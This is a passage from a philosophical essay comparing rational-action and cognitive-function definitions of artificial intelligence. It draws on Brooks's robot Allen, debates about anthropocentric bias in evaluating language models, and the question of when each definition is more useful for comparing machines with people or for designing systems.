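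Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, describes one of these robots, Allen. One layer of control kept it from hitting things, a second made it wander and a third made it explore distant places. A layer became active only when the one below was not busy. Allen had no model of the office for planning or reasoning. Müller adds that the states of its logic gates depended on the state of the world, so one could say that they represented it. In a later passage quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks called the criticism that he rejected all representation invalid and allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world".

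Allen shows that a machine can cope with a changing environment while predicting very little. It clearly perceived, and its layers were arranged so that it could choose in a simple way, but its design did not require it to learn. Its success therefore counts against the first premise if "many novel situations" means many arrangements of chairs and people.

But Allen had only a few goals. Nobody could ask it to fetch a parcel from the third floor and then either repair a machine or find an engineer, whichever was more likely to work. The theorem concerns agents that can accept thousands of such instructions, so Allen is not a counterexample to it. Looking at the world is also not enough for the bets in the proof, because the robot has to commit itself before it sees how often the door will open. It can rely only on some knowledge of how the door tends to behave. Brooks's slogan works best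 when mistakes do little harm and the agent can look again.

### Functions performed in an alien way

The second premise is that people associate perceiving, predicting, learning and choosing with human minds. They do associate these words with human minds, but a machine may do these things so differently from a person that one could doubt whether they are the same functions.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue against this doubt. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a machine lacks real competence just because its method differs from people's. They argue that competence depends on how general and flexible the method is, rather than how human it is.

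They also consider the reply that human cognition has to be the standard because it is the only clear example. They accept human cognition as a starting point but not as a requirement, since a definition of "memory" that mentioned nerve cells would rule out computers before anyone had examined one.

This defence works for functions that can be described without reference to how people perform them, such as addition. It becomes weaker as the descriptions become broader. Allen's use of sensors and the swarm's use of a trail on the ground count as perceiving and remembering only in a loose sense, which few people have in mind when they associate those functions with human minds. Burnell and colleagues, who also judge a system by what it accomplishes, think artificial systems probably have cognitive processes that people lack. A system that relied mainly on these processes could act very well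 but have few cognitive functions that people would recognise.

The convergence argument therefore depends on each function having the same meaning in both premises. The first premise is safest when "predicting" means only that an agent's choices carry information about what will happen, while the second is safest when it means what a person does in thinking ahead. If both premises use the thinner meaning, the definitions converge, but "cognitive function" then covers a great deal that has little to do with minds. Nobody has shown that a general agent must have the functions in the full human sense. A reasonable intermediate claim is that a machine that handles many new and complicated tasks will probably have to work out the consequences of its actions by some general method, which most people would accept as a kind of thinking ahead. This is a claim about what engineers are likely to build,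 and a future machine could prove it wrong.

Even if the claim is right, it does not cover everything people associate with minds. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, including social cognition, the ability to interpret other people and respond to them suitably. A machine that explored distant planets alone might never need social cognition.

### What each definition is better for

The cognitive-function definition is usually more useful for comparing machines with human workers, because people already describe the tasks that make up jobs in its terms. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tests to a machine and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then reporting the percentage of people the machine outperforms on each faculty. For the comparison to be fair, the people and the machine need similar preparation. Millière and Rathkopf describe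 a study in which people beat language models at judging complicated nested sentences, but only the people had received training for the task. When another researcher gave the models a few examples, they did at least as well as the people.

Such a profile does not show whether a machine can do a particular job, and Burnell and colleagues say that anyone deploying a system should also test it on that job. Russell goes further and predicts that direct comparisons with people will be meaningless once machines have general abilities, because the machines will already be far ahead in many areas. But an employer would still want to know where the machines were behind people.

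The rational-action definition is the better guide for designing a system. An instruction to build something that remembers does not specify what it should remember or for how long. An objective and a description of the environment do much more to settle these questions, and writing the objective requires the designer to decide what success means. For example, the makers of a chess program for practice games may want an opponent that makes believable mistakes, which a program that aims only to win will not do. Cognitive functions are useful again for diagnosing failures. A delivery robot that keeps arriving late may be seeing badly or planning badly, and the two faults need different repairs.

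The rational-action definition also suits systems unlike people, but an observer has to know what the system is trying to achieve. Richens and colleagues point out that one can work out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its world, or a model of its world from its behaviour and its goal. Someone who meets an unfamiliar machine may have only the behaviour. Many combinations of beliefs and goals could explain it, and some combination would fit even a machine that acts at random. The observer can start instead from familiar cognitive functions, such as memory. If the machine seems to avoid places where it was damaged before, the observer can guess that it remembers them, test the guess by moving the danger, and drop the word "remember" if the machine is doing something else.
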